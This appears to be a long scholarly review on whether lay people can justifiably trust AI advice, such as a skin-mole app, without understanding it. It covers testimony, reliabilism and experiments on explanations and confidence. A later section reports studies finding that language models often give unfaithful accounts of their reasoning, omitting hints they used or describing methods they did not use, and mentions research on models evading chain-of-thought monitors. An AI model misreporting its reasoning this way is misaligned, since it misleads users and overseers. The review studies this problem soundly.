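Some philosophers would reject the first step. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, even if they know nothing about the speaker. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that what we learn about a speaker can easily outweigh any such default. In his example, a man resting in his parked car with his eyes shut hears someone describe the passing traffic and believes the descriptions. He is no longer justified in believing them once he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

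Goldman also suggests that children may learn to trust speech from experience, since they can see that adults are usually looking at what they are talking about. This kind of experience gives us little evidence about language models, which can write equally fluently whether or not their training covered the subject. So it seems reasonable to ask for some positive evidence of reliability before trusting an AI with anything important.

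Durán has reviewed the debate about whether trust needs an "extra factor" beyond reliance. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can or should trust a machine in this fuller sense. But the woman still has to decide whether to depend on the app, whatever we call her attitude.

### Relying on people who know

The claim that only understanding gives good reason for trust is much harder to defend. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of them but not all, and some would be too difficult for him. He struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and suspects he could never assess the evidence for relativity.

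Hardwig argues that beliefs based on an expert's word can still be rational, because one person can have good reasons to believe that another person has good reasons. A patient's reasons for believing her cardiologist add nothing to the medical evidence, but they are evidence that the cardiologist has done the work needed to know the answer. If that were not enough, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and they would become more so as the society learned more. Hardwig also concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. For example, a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on her illness and make her own diagnosis.

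He adds that people can pass trust along a chain, from a patient to her family doctor to a cardiologist, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. A dermatologist who tells the woman that her mole is harmless has examined it, but when the app classifies it as harmless, the chain ends with people who tested the app on other moles. They may have excellent evidence that the app is usually right, but nobody has examined her mole.

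Goldman objects that Hardwig makes a lay person's trust sound blind. A juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight, and a novice can look for similar evidence about an expert. Goldman considers five kinds: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified third parties think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Someone who knows no astronomy can't follow the reasoning behind a predicted eclipse, but she can check whether the eclipse happens when predicted.

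Some of this evidence is less useful for AI, but track records may be more useful than they are for human experts, since testers can run an app on thousands of photographs with known biopsy results, and hardly any dermatologist has a published score. Agreement is often weaker evidence than it seems, because three apps trained on the same photographs may share the same mistakes, just as disciples who repeat a guru's opinions add no support for them. The quality of the arguments is probably the least useful. Goldman warns that when a novice sees one expert answer objections more quickly and smoothly than another, the difference can come from polish, and language models are polished on almost every subject.

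### Evidence from results alone

Medicine has many examples of trust without understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have given lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it helps. Trust in these drugs is justified because patients do better with them than without them.

Sometimes doctors did have an explanation, and it misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Researchers also expected beta-carotene to protect people from lung cancer. In a large trial among people at high risk, those who took it with a form of vitamin A had higher rates of lung cancer and death, and the researchers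 stopped the trial early. An engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand is a good reason to trust the bridge, because the theory behind the explanation is nearly complete. In fields where theories fail as often as they do in medicine, a test result is usually a better reason for trust than an explanation.

Durán and Formanek turn this into a general answer to the argument from opacity. They build on reliabilism, Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes one good cup, the next will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. In their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable computation produced it, even if she cannot follow the steps. Durán later extended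 the view from simulations to algorithms in *Beyond Transparency*.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable. Developers of the mole app could check that the software carries out the intended calculation and that its answers match biopsies. They could also compare its answers with those of models built in other ways, look at how well the same methods have worked before, and ask dermatologists, although Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak evidence by itself. To illustrate agreement between models, they cite two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. Both put the peak at almost the same time, but the regional model had 5 to 10 per cent more people falling ill. Someone who understood neither program could see why these results are a reason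 to believe the timing and to be less sure of the size of the epidemic.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether people who ask for an interpretation of an algorithm really want one. Often they want a justification for relying on it, or assurance that it doesn't discriminate, and there may be other ways to get these. For example, testers can compare error rates for men and women without knowing how the algorithm reached its answers. An account of the algorithm's inner workings may not justify its answer. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper compares this to someone who is asked why they gave an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

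*Justifiability and AI* similarly distinguishes the reason that moves someone to act from a reason that makes the act a good one. The app's test results could give the woman a good reason to follow it, even if she does not know what produced its answer.

### The limits of a track record

A track record is a reason for trust only if new cases resemble the old ones. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for other patients. This was accurate because doctors usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home some of the patients who most needed treatment. More tests on similar records would not have exposed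 the problem, but a doctor who saw how the model treated asthma would have spotted it.

A reliabilist can answer that nobody had tested the model for that purpose. It predicted deaths under existing care, and choosing whom to admit is a different task that needs its own trial, just as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness. This seems right, but somebody still has to notice that the task or the patients have changed, which is easier if they know roughly what the system responds to. Grote takes a position of this kind in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity in medical AI is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it.

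Averages can also hide large differences between cases. Suppose testers try the mole app on 1,000 photographs, 900 of light skin and 100 of dark skin. It is right about 873 of the 900 and 77 of the 100, which makes 95 per cent overall. The woman has dark skin, so 77 per cent is the better guide for her. The figure might change again if the testers counted only people of her age, or only photographs taken in a dim bathroom. As they narrowed the group further, they would soon run out of cases like hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises outside AI too, but a doctor who prescribes lithium can at least look up what kinds of patient took part in the trials and judge whether hers is similar.

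Testing a model separately on different kinds of case can narrow the gap. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that chooses between two answers and is right only half the time overall, but does much better on some kinds of case than on others. It might be right about 45 of 50 loan applicants in one group and 5 of 50 in another, for example. A loan officer who knew this could accept its answers for the first group, reverse them for the second, and be right 90 per cent of the time. In the paper's example, an explanation of the model reveals the pattern, but a table of test results by group would do so just as well, and the officer would not need to know how the model works.

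Averages also don't distinguish trivial mistakes from terrible ones. Humphreys has objected that if a facial recognition algorithm used to identify suspects misidentifies a single person, the error may be serious enough for us to stop calling the algorithm reliable, even if it barely changes the statistics. Reporting the gravest errors separately could help, but measuring rare errors requires very large tests.

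Someone also has to vouch for the testing. Durán and Formanek expect a researcher who relies on a test to have reasons for thinking it sound, whereas ordinary reliabilism does not require people to know that their methods are reliable. Those reasons will rest on other methods, which also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* includes the public among the groups who cannot responsibly just assume that a system's results are correct. But members of the public can hardly audit a clinical trial, so in practice they have to rely on people who can, as Hardwig described.

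Replying to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that trust in AI-based science does not need full transparency. This is plausible as long as the people who tested the AI could have found failures and would have had to report them. A company that tests its own app and advertises a single accuracy figure gives the woman little reason to trust the app, even if the figure is true.

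These limits are real, but they don't show that only understanding can justify trust. Even if the woman fully understood how the app works, someone would still have to compare its answers with biopsies to find out how often it is wrong about moles.

### Warranted trust

A person can have good reasons for trusting a system that doesn't deserve that trust. If the developers had forged the test results and fooled the regulator, the woman's trust would be reasonable but misplaced. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues therefore distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the system, from both trust and trusting behaviour.

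Jacovi and colleagues say that people trust an AI to keep to some "contract", such as being accurate or not discriminating by race, and that the AI is trustworthy if it can keep to it. They consider trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company with a large budget builds an accurate model and an attractive interface, and a user trusts the model because of the interface. She may never be let down, but her trust is unwarranted because she would trust the model just as much if it were bad.

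One proposed test of whether trust is warranted is to measure people's trust in a model, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Many experiments on explanations can't show whether trust is warranted, because they compare trust with and without explanations for a single model. If an explanation raises trust by the same amount for a good model and a damaged one, the added trust is unwarranted, however pleased users are with the explanation.

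According to Jacovi and colleagues, warranted trust can come from a system's reasoning or from its behaviour. They compare the first to trusting a doctor who supports her claims with respected studies, and the second to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a demanding medical school.

Trust based on reasoning requires that the user correctly understands how the system reasons, and that this matches her own idea of good reasoning. Lay people usually fail the second requirement on expert tasks. A decision tree for skin cancer might be small enough for the woman to follow every branch, but she would not know whether they were the right branches. The argument from opacity is therefore wrong about the obstacle, which is her lack of expertise. Even a perfectly transparent app would leave her little better off, as Chen and colleagues' proof would suggest.

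A lay person might still catch some bad reasoning in an AI's explanation. Anyone can see that the number of commas in an essay should not affect its grade, or that a stray hair is not a symptom. An explanation can therefore sometimes give lay people good reason to distrust the AI, even when it can't give them good reason to trust it.

Checking a system's reasoning against one's own beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs, even for professionals. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment run in 2019 and 2020 with 156 counsellors at six job centres in the European Union. A model estimated how likely each newly registered person was to stay unemployed for a year or more, and the counsellors could keep or change its assessment. At three of the centres, they also saw six features that had influenced the assessment.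 Their decisions were worse when one of these features clashed with their existing beliefs. Wan and colleagues think the clash drew attention away from other relevant facts about the person. Some of the dermatologists in the 2025 melanoma study also did worse with explanations.

Trust based on behaviour doesn't require any of this knowledge. It can come from an expert's opinion of the system, from its results in actual use or from a test on cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if the evaluation is also sound, which means the test cases must resemble the ones the user will face.

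### Whether feeling that one understands is evidence

Few people look for test results before they take advice from an AI. They are more likely to read its reasons and judge whether they make sense. The feeling that the reasons make sense may be some evidence that the reader has understood, and philosophers of science have argued for two decades about how strong that evidence is.

J. D. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem obvious once we know it. For centuries, European doctors thought they understood disease as an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and this false theory presumably felt as clear to them as a true one would have. In Trout's view, the feeling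 is a valid cue to understanding only when the explanation is accurate, so people can't use it to check accuracy.

Petri Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, treats understanding as an ability, mainly the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. The feeling of understanding is a fallible sign of this ability, and scientists misread it too, so on this account tested understanding is what matters.

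C. Thi Nguyen (2021) argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people use a sense of clarity as a signal that they have thought about a matter enough. This usually works well, but other people can produce the feeling artificially and get us to stop inquiring too soon. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which suddenly make a confusing world seem to make sense, and institutions that reduce complicated values to a single number. AI developers could have the same effect unintentionally if they keep whichever explanations users rate as clearest, because they would be selecting for the feeling that makes users stop inquiring, whether or not the advice is right. Users who get that feeling will underestimate the chance of error and skip worthwhile checks.

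Stephen Grimm defends the feeling of understanding in *Reliability and the Sense of Understanding* (2009). He argues that an explanation feels right when it fits with what a person already believes, so the feeling can be fairly reliable in people whose background beliefs are accurate. In his reply to Trout, *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004), Henk de Regt mainly argues that scientists can use a theory to explain something only if they find it intelligible, meaning that they can work with it and see roughly what follows from it. This is a skill, closer to the ability Ylikoski describes than to a feeling, though the paper is sometimes read as another defence of the feeling.

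Grimm's condition matters most for lay people. When a mechanic hears why an engine is misfiring and thinks "that makes sense", the thought draws on years of seeing which repairs worked. A dermatologist who reads about an uneven border can draw on similar experience. The woman with the app has no such experience, so her feeling of understanding is least reliable in the subjects where she most needs advice. She also cannot use it to tell whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible.

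Feeling that you understand something is evidence that you do only if the feeling is more common among people who understand than among people who don't. Suppose that half of an app's users understand it, and that 90 per cent of those users feel that they understand it, as do 80 per cent of the users who don't. Then about 53 per cent of the users who feel that they understand the app really do (0.45/(0.45 + 0.40)). If only 20 per cent of the users who don't understand it had the feeling, the figure would be 82 per cent. We can't determine through philosophy which figure is closer to the truth.

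### What a lay person would need to know

If trust can rest on test results, the woman needs to know much less than the argument from opacity requires, but more than most apps would tell her. She needs to know what the testers tried the app on, and whether that included moles and skin like hers. She also needs to know how often the app is wrong when it gives the answer she received, since an app can have an excellent overall score and still miss many melanomas. Finally, she needs to know who did the testing and whether they stood to gain from a good result.

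This would tell her how far to trust the app in general. To know when not to trust it, she also needs to know its main weaknesses, for instance that it does badly with blurred photographs or was never tested on moles that bleed. Otherwise she would have to check every answer or none. Loi (2022) and a co-author draw on an account in which trusting a system means relying on it without monitoring it. Hardly anyone can monitor everything they rely on, so a lay person needs to know where monitoring is worth the trouble.

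The app could show all of this in a few sentences. She might read that a group of hospitals with no stake in the app had tested it on 4,000 moles, 600 of them on dark skin, and that of the moles on dark skin it classified as harmless, one in 100 had turned out to be a melanoma. She would then know enough to decide whether to make an appointment, without having learned anything about neural networks or the borders of moles.

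## Experiments comparing felt and tested understanding

A feeling of understanding is weak evidence of real understanding if people who don't understand have it nearly as often as people who do. To compare the two groups, researchers ask people how well they understand something and then test them. Psychologists did this with everyday objects such as zips and can openers long before anyone did it with AI.

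### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants first learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things. They wrote a step-by-step account of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. On average, ratings fell by about a point after people tried to explain.

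The fall was much smaller for facts and film plots, and there was none for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. Someone who tries to recall the capital of Peru finds out at once whether she knows it, because she either comes up with a name or doesn't. It is harder for her to judge whether she has fully explained how a zip works. She can name the slider and the teeth, and can easily mistake this for knowing how the slider makes the teeth lock. She may also overestimate how much she remembers of zips she has looked at, and she has probably never practised explaining one.

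Part of the fall may come from a change in what people think they are rating. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suggested that people first rate how well they know what a device does, and only think about its parts when they have to explain it. They gave 83 students the same kind of task with a zip and a hand pump, but told some of them from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. This instruction eliminated the illusion for the pump and reduced it for the zip. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which buttons to press, not how radio waves carry sound. A user who agrees that she "understands how the AI works" might likewise mean only that she knows how to use it.

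The usual account is that explaining shows people particular gaps in their knowledge. But three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms, so trying to explain something may make people more modest in general. In support of the usual account, Marsh and a colleague found that people lowered their ratings of their own understanding more when they thought their explanation was incomplete. Both accounts could be true. A fall in ratings doesn't show by itself that the first rating was too high, so researchers also need to compare ratings with a test.

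### The same procedure with an AI

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) applied the procedure to AI explanations and added a test. Their 147 participants, most of whom had no practical knowledge of AI, played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Red and blue shading showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. For example, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate for one borrower by 7 percentage points from the average of 32 per cent.

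Forty participants worked with a moderator and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage.

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (left out) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
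| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised felt understanding, but test scores were low. Online participants answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and those in moderated sessions answered 2.85. Guessing would have given 1.86, so people had learned something about the model, but on average they scored less than one question above chance. The test was hard, though. Six questions asked which fifth of the scale the model's estimate would fall in, and a person could know which facts mattered most and still answer incorrectly. Some of the final drop in felt understanding may reflect surprise at the test's difficulty.

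Writing an explanation lowered self-ratings of understanding only in the moderated group, whose members spent much longer on each stage. Members of the online group, who worked alone, stayed confident until they saw their scores, and then rated themselves lower than they had before seeing any explanations. People using an AI at home are more like the online group, but they never get a score.

### Empty explanations and a hidden defect

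If explanations can raise felt understanding without teaching people much, they may not need any content. Eiband and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), using an app that recommended meals. Some participants saw real reasons for the recommendations, some saw sentences that looked like reasons but carried no information, and some saw no explanation. Participants trusted the app about as much with the empty reasons as with the real ones. But the experiment had only 30 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a difference.

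The idea came from a 1978 study in which people at a photocopier were more willing to let a stranger go first if she added the empty reason that she had to make copies. The reason no longer helped when she had many pages to copy. People may look harder at a reason when more depends on it, which would make empty explanations less dangerous in serious decisions. Later results are mixed. According to the review in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, even incorrect explanations increased trust in some experiments, while nonsensical ones reduced it in others.

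Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether explanations would help people notice a specific fault in an AI system. The systems answered questions about pictures. For half the items, the researchers secretly gave the system a greyscale copy of a picture that participants saw in colour. The researchers used only questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale. Eighty people saw just the answers, and another 80 also saw the systems' written reasons. For each item, both groups rated from 1 to 5 how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials and understood the scene.

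On the greyscale items, average ratings of the systems' colour recognition were higher with reasons (1.9 to 2.4) than without them (about 1.7 to 1.8). Reasons should have exposed the fault, since a system that can't detect colour has no basis for mentioning it. Ratings of every other ability rose too. The higher ratings may have been fair for shapes, which the systems could still detect, but not for colours. In one case, the system's reason for a wrong answer cited "a large yellow shiny cylinder". The word "yellow" probably came from the question.

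Participants still gave low ratings, because they could see for themselves that the answers were wrong. The woman with the mole can't tell whether the answer she gets is wrong. But each participant saw faulty and intact systems in random order. Someone who used a single colour-blind system for a week would have had a better chance of spotting the pattern.

### How correct an explanation has to be

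Explanations in actual use are usually only partly correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how much correctness matters, using a task in which nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Its 200 participants looked at jagged curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each curve had a stretch with either an added peak, which put it in class A, or an added valley, which put it in class B. Random ups and downs of similar size hid this stretch, but a coloured overlay, which served as the explanation, showed participants where to look. In four groups, the overlay covered 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the right stretch, with the rest shifted to one side. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer each time, and then predicted its answers for 20 new curves without feedback.

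| Correctness of the overlay | Predictions that were right | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 69.0 per cent | 14 of 51 |
| 85 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 17 of 51 |
| 70 per cent | 54.4 per cent | 4 of 50 |
| 55 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so people with the two worst overlays learned almost nothing. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent could be due to chance, or the true difference could be larger. Every group had an overlay, so the experiment can't show whether the bad ones simply didn't help or distracted people from a pattern they would otherwise have found.

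With a fully correct overlay, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, while most of the others did little better than guess, a split that the averages don't show. With overlays that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody predicted more than 15. A faithful explanation therefore made understanding possible, but more than half of the people who received one still couldn't predict the AI well. The format itself seems to have confused some participants. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas and didn't mention the curve underneath.

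Some participants also predicted well without describing the rule correctly. Of the 23 good predictors in the fully correct group, 12 stated the right rule, nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The nine may have learned to read the overlay without grasping the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Felt understanding fell much less than performance. In the fully correct group, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With overlays that were 70 and 55 per cent correct, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, though hardly any of them can have been right. These figures give a rough idea of how common the feeling is among people who don't understand. If about 38 per cent of the 28 weaker predictors in the fully correct group also had it, they would make up 11 of the roughly 30 people in that group who said they understood. The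 other 19, or about 63 per cent, would have been good predictors, compared with 45 per cent of the whole group. On this estimate, feeling that one understands the AI is a weak sign of understanding it.

Even this modest value depended on the explanation being correct. In the group given fully correct explanations, five ratings of the explanation, including felt understanding, correlated with prediction scores at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. The same ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), which suggests that they mainly reflected a general impression of the explanation. Users usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so they can't know whether their felt understanding is informative.

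### Why explanations seem clearer than they are

One reason is that when something is easy to read or picture, people take that as a sign that they know it. This is often sensible, since familiar things do come to mind more easily. But *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes* describes how a photograph that doesn't show how a process works can make people think they know more about it, apparently because related thoughts and images come more easily. A heatmap on a photograph of a mole might have the same effect, and so might two smoothly written sentences. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* adds that people who understand the observable part of something tend to assume they also understand the mechanism behind it.

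People also read more into an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people four kinds of explanation, all faithful to the model. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and one it left open. Suppose the mole app reports that it would have called the mole suspicious if the border had been more ragged. A reader could easily think that the border counted for more than colour or size, but the explanation leaves that open.

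Participants were better at recognising the information an explanation contained than what it left out. They best understood lists of feature importance and pictures of how the model divides up cases, but these were also the kinds they most often read too much into. People who correctly read the stated information were more confident than those who didn't, whereas people who recognised what the explanation left out were less confident than those who drew conclusions it didn't support. Making an explanation easier to read may therefore increase misreading as well as understanding, unless readers are also told what they can't conclude from it.

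Chromik and colleagues saw this in one participant, who was shown correct shading for each loan request but generalized from a few of them that self-employed people in rural areas were a high risk. The participant missed that another fact, such as gender, had also affected the estimate.

A third reason is that people confuse what a machine can tell them with what they know themselves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, argues that this confusion will grow as AI supplies information more smoothly. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil demonstrated the effect with search engines in 2015. People who had looked up explanations online later rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects higher than people who had not searched rated theirs.

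With language models, the confusion extends to people's estimates of their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Welsch and colleagues, 2026), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population had without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points out of 20. A second experiment with 452 people had similar results.

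Low scorers on such tests usually overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, but with AI, people misjudged their scores to a similar degree whatever their ability. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. General education about AI may therefore not correct overconfidence, although a correlation can't show that the knowledge caused it. The three-point gain is less certain than the four-point overestimate because it relies on a comparison population from earlier research, whereas the overestimate compares people's guesses with their own results. The overestimate is also more worrying for anyone deciding whether to check an answer.

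### Whether language models report their real reasons

In the experiment with the curves, the researchers knew how correct each overlay was because they had made both the overlays and the rule. Nobody knows in advance how correct a language model's written reasons are, so researchers usually test them by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the change appears in the reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and other researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Claude's explanations that left out the hint were also longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not have used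 length as a sign of faithfulness.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation is plausible and would teach a child to add, but it is a false account of how the model did it and wouldn't help anyone predict when the model might add wrongly.

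These results come from models that newer ones have replaced, and unfaithful reasoning may be much rarer without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and argued for each. This happened for 13 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test detects only reasoning that contradicts itself, so a model with a consistent hidden bias would pass.

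The faithfulness of a model's written reasoning also depends on whether the model needs that reasoning to solve the task. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to solve without writing out the steps. A model can often pick a multiple-choice option without writing out steps, so the reasons it gives may have nothing to do with its choice. The same is true of reasons a model writes after it has answered, which many apps display.

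Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used the more practical standard of whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to related questions. Across 18 recent models, the explanations achieved between 11 and 37 per cent of the possible improvement in prediction, but 5 to 15 per cent of them were badly misleading. The observers were other language models, which read every word. The experiment with the curves suggests that many people would learn less from the same text.

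The evidence overall is against both treating a model's stated reasons as a record of how it reached its answer and dismissing them as noise. The reasons contain both true and false information about what the model will do next, and a lay person cannot tell which is which from reading them.

### Which tests are demanding enough

Asking people to predict an AI's answers is a far better test of understanding than asking them to rate their own understanding, but people can score well without knowing how the AI works. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people 24 photographs of meals with their true fat content and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would judge the share of fat to be above a certain level. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so anyone who always predicted that it would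 be right would have scored 75 per cent. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same strategy would score 95 per cent. A prediction test therefore has to include plenty of the AI's mistakes, and researchers should report the results on those separately.

Predicting an AI's output is also only a proxy for the decisions people want to make. In a second experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to judge the fat content of meals themselves, with the AI's advice. Each person saw two kinds of explanation: similar meals with known fat content, and lists of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In the prediction task, people had preferred and trusted the similar meals more. When making their own decisions, people preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they were better at catching the AI's errors with the similar meals.

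Buçinca and colleagues think the difference arises because a prediction task forces people to study the AI, whereas people making a decision can ignore it or skim its reasons. Even asking participants to think aloud seemed to make them work harder. A test of what people can understand when they try may therefore be a poor guide to what they will understand in everyday use.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* argues that an explanation should at least help people predict the AI, because one that can't do so in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This seems right for users who know nothing else about the subject, but it is less convincing for experts. A dermatologist who can't predict a diagnostic app's output may still use its explanation to notice a feature of the mole she had overlooked, and so reach the right diagnosis.

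The most relevant test for someone deciding whether to follow advice is whether she can tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones on new cases, without being told afterwards which were which. Asking her to predict the system's answers and state its rule also helps to show why she succeeds or fails. The test needs enough cases that she is unlikely to score well by guessing. If half the answers are wrong, a person who guesses has about a one in six chance of sorting at least seven of ten cases correctly, but only about a 2 per cent chance of sorting at least 15 of 20. The woman with the mole could take such a test in a few minutes, using photographs of other people's moles and the app's reasons for each answer. If she did no better than chance, she would have good grounds for deciding about her own mole without regard to how clear the app's reasons seemed.

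## Experiments on lay people's accuracy and confidence

People usually consult an AI to answer a question of their own. Researchers have recreated this situation with people who have no special training, measuring how often they answer correctly and asking how confident they are. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations and did not make their AI-assisted answers more accurate. Language models now write far more fluent explanations, so researchers have tested again whether explanations help.

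### The answer first, then the explanation

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing the answer first. The 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a set of patterned panels with one missing, and earned more for each correct solution. They first chose a panel and rated their confidence. Then they saw the AI's choice and could change their own, and finally saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a short text by a language model or a heatmap of the puzzle. The screen displayed the AI's past accuracy, which was about 76 per cent.

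| Stage | Correct answers | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0 per cent | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8 per cent | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8 per cent | 3.81 |

All of the improvement came from the AI's answer, and participants could have gained more from it. If the AI did as well on these puzzles as it had in the past, someone who copied its answer every time would have been right about three times in four. Participants adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 36 per cent of the time when they were most confident.

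Confidence rose only after the explanation, by a fifth of a point. That would make sense if explanations make people feel they understand without teaching them much. But no group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise may come from thinking about it for longer.

Other experiments found no such rise in confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. Average confidence was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people making parole decisions were almost equally confident without AI, with AI and with AI plus explanations. Explanations may raise confidence in some tasks, but they don't do so in general.

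### Reasons, heatmaps and probabilities

In their second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten hard puzzles each. Twenty people worked alone. Four more groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with written reasons, a heatmap or the probability the model gave to each option. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six of the ten. People working alone got 24.6 per cent right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. None of the additions changed accuracy significantly compared with the answer by itself.

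The groups seemed to differ more in how they dealt with the AI's mistakes. People who saw written reasons had an agreement rate of 84.2 per cent and a recovery rate of 16.2 per cent. People who saw probabilities had rates of 75.8 and 37.5 per cent. That difference in recovery would matter a good deal if it were real, but each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers, so the recovery rates represent just 13 and 30 corrections. If there were no real difference among the four groups, differences at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 18 (p = .055), which narrowly misses the usual standard of one in 20.

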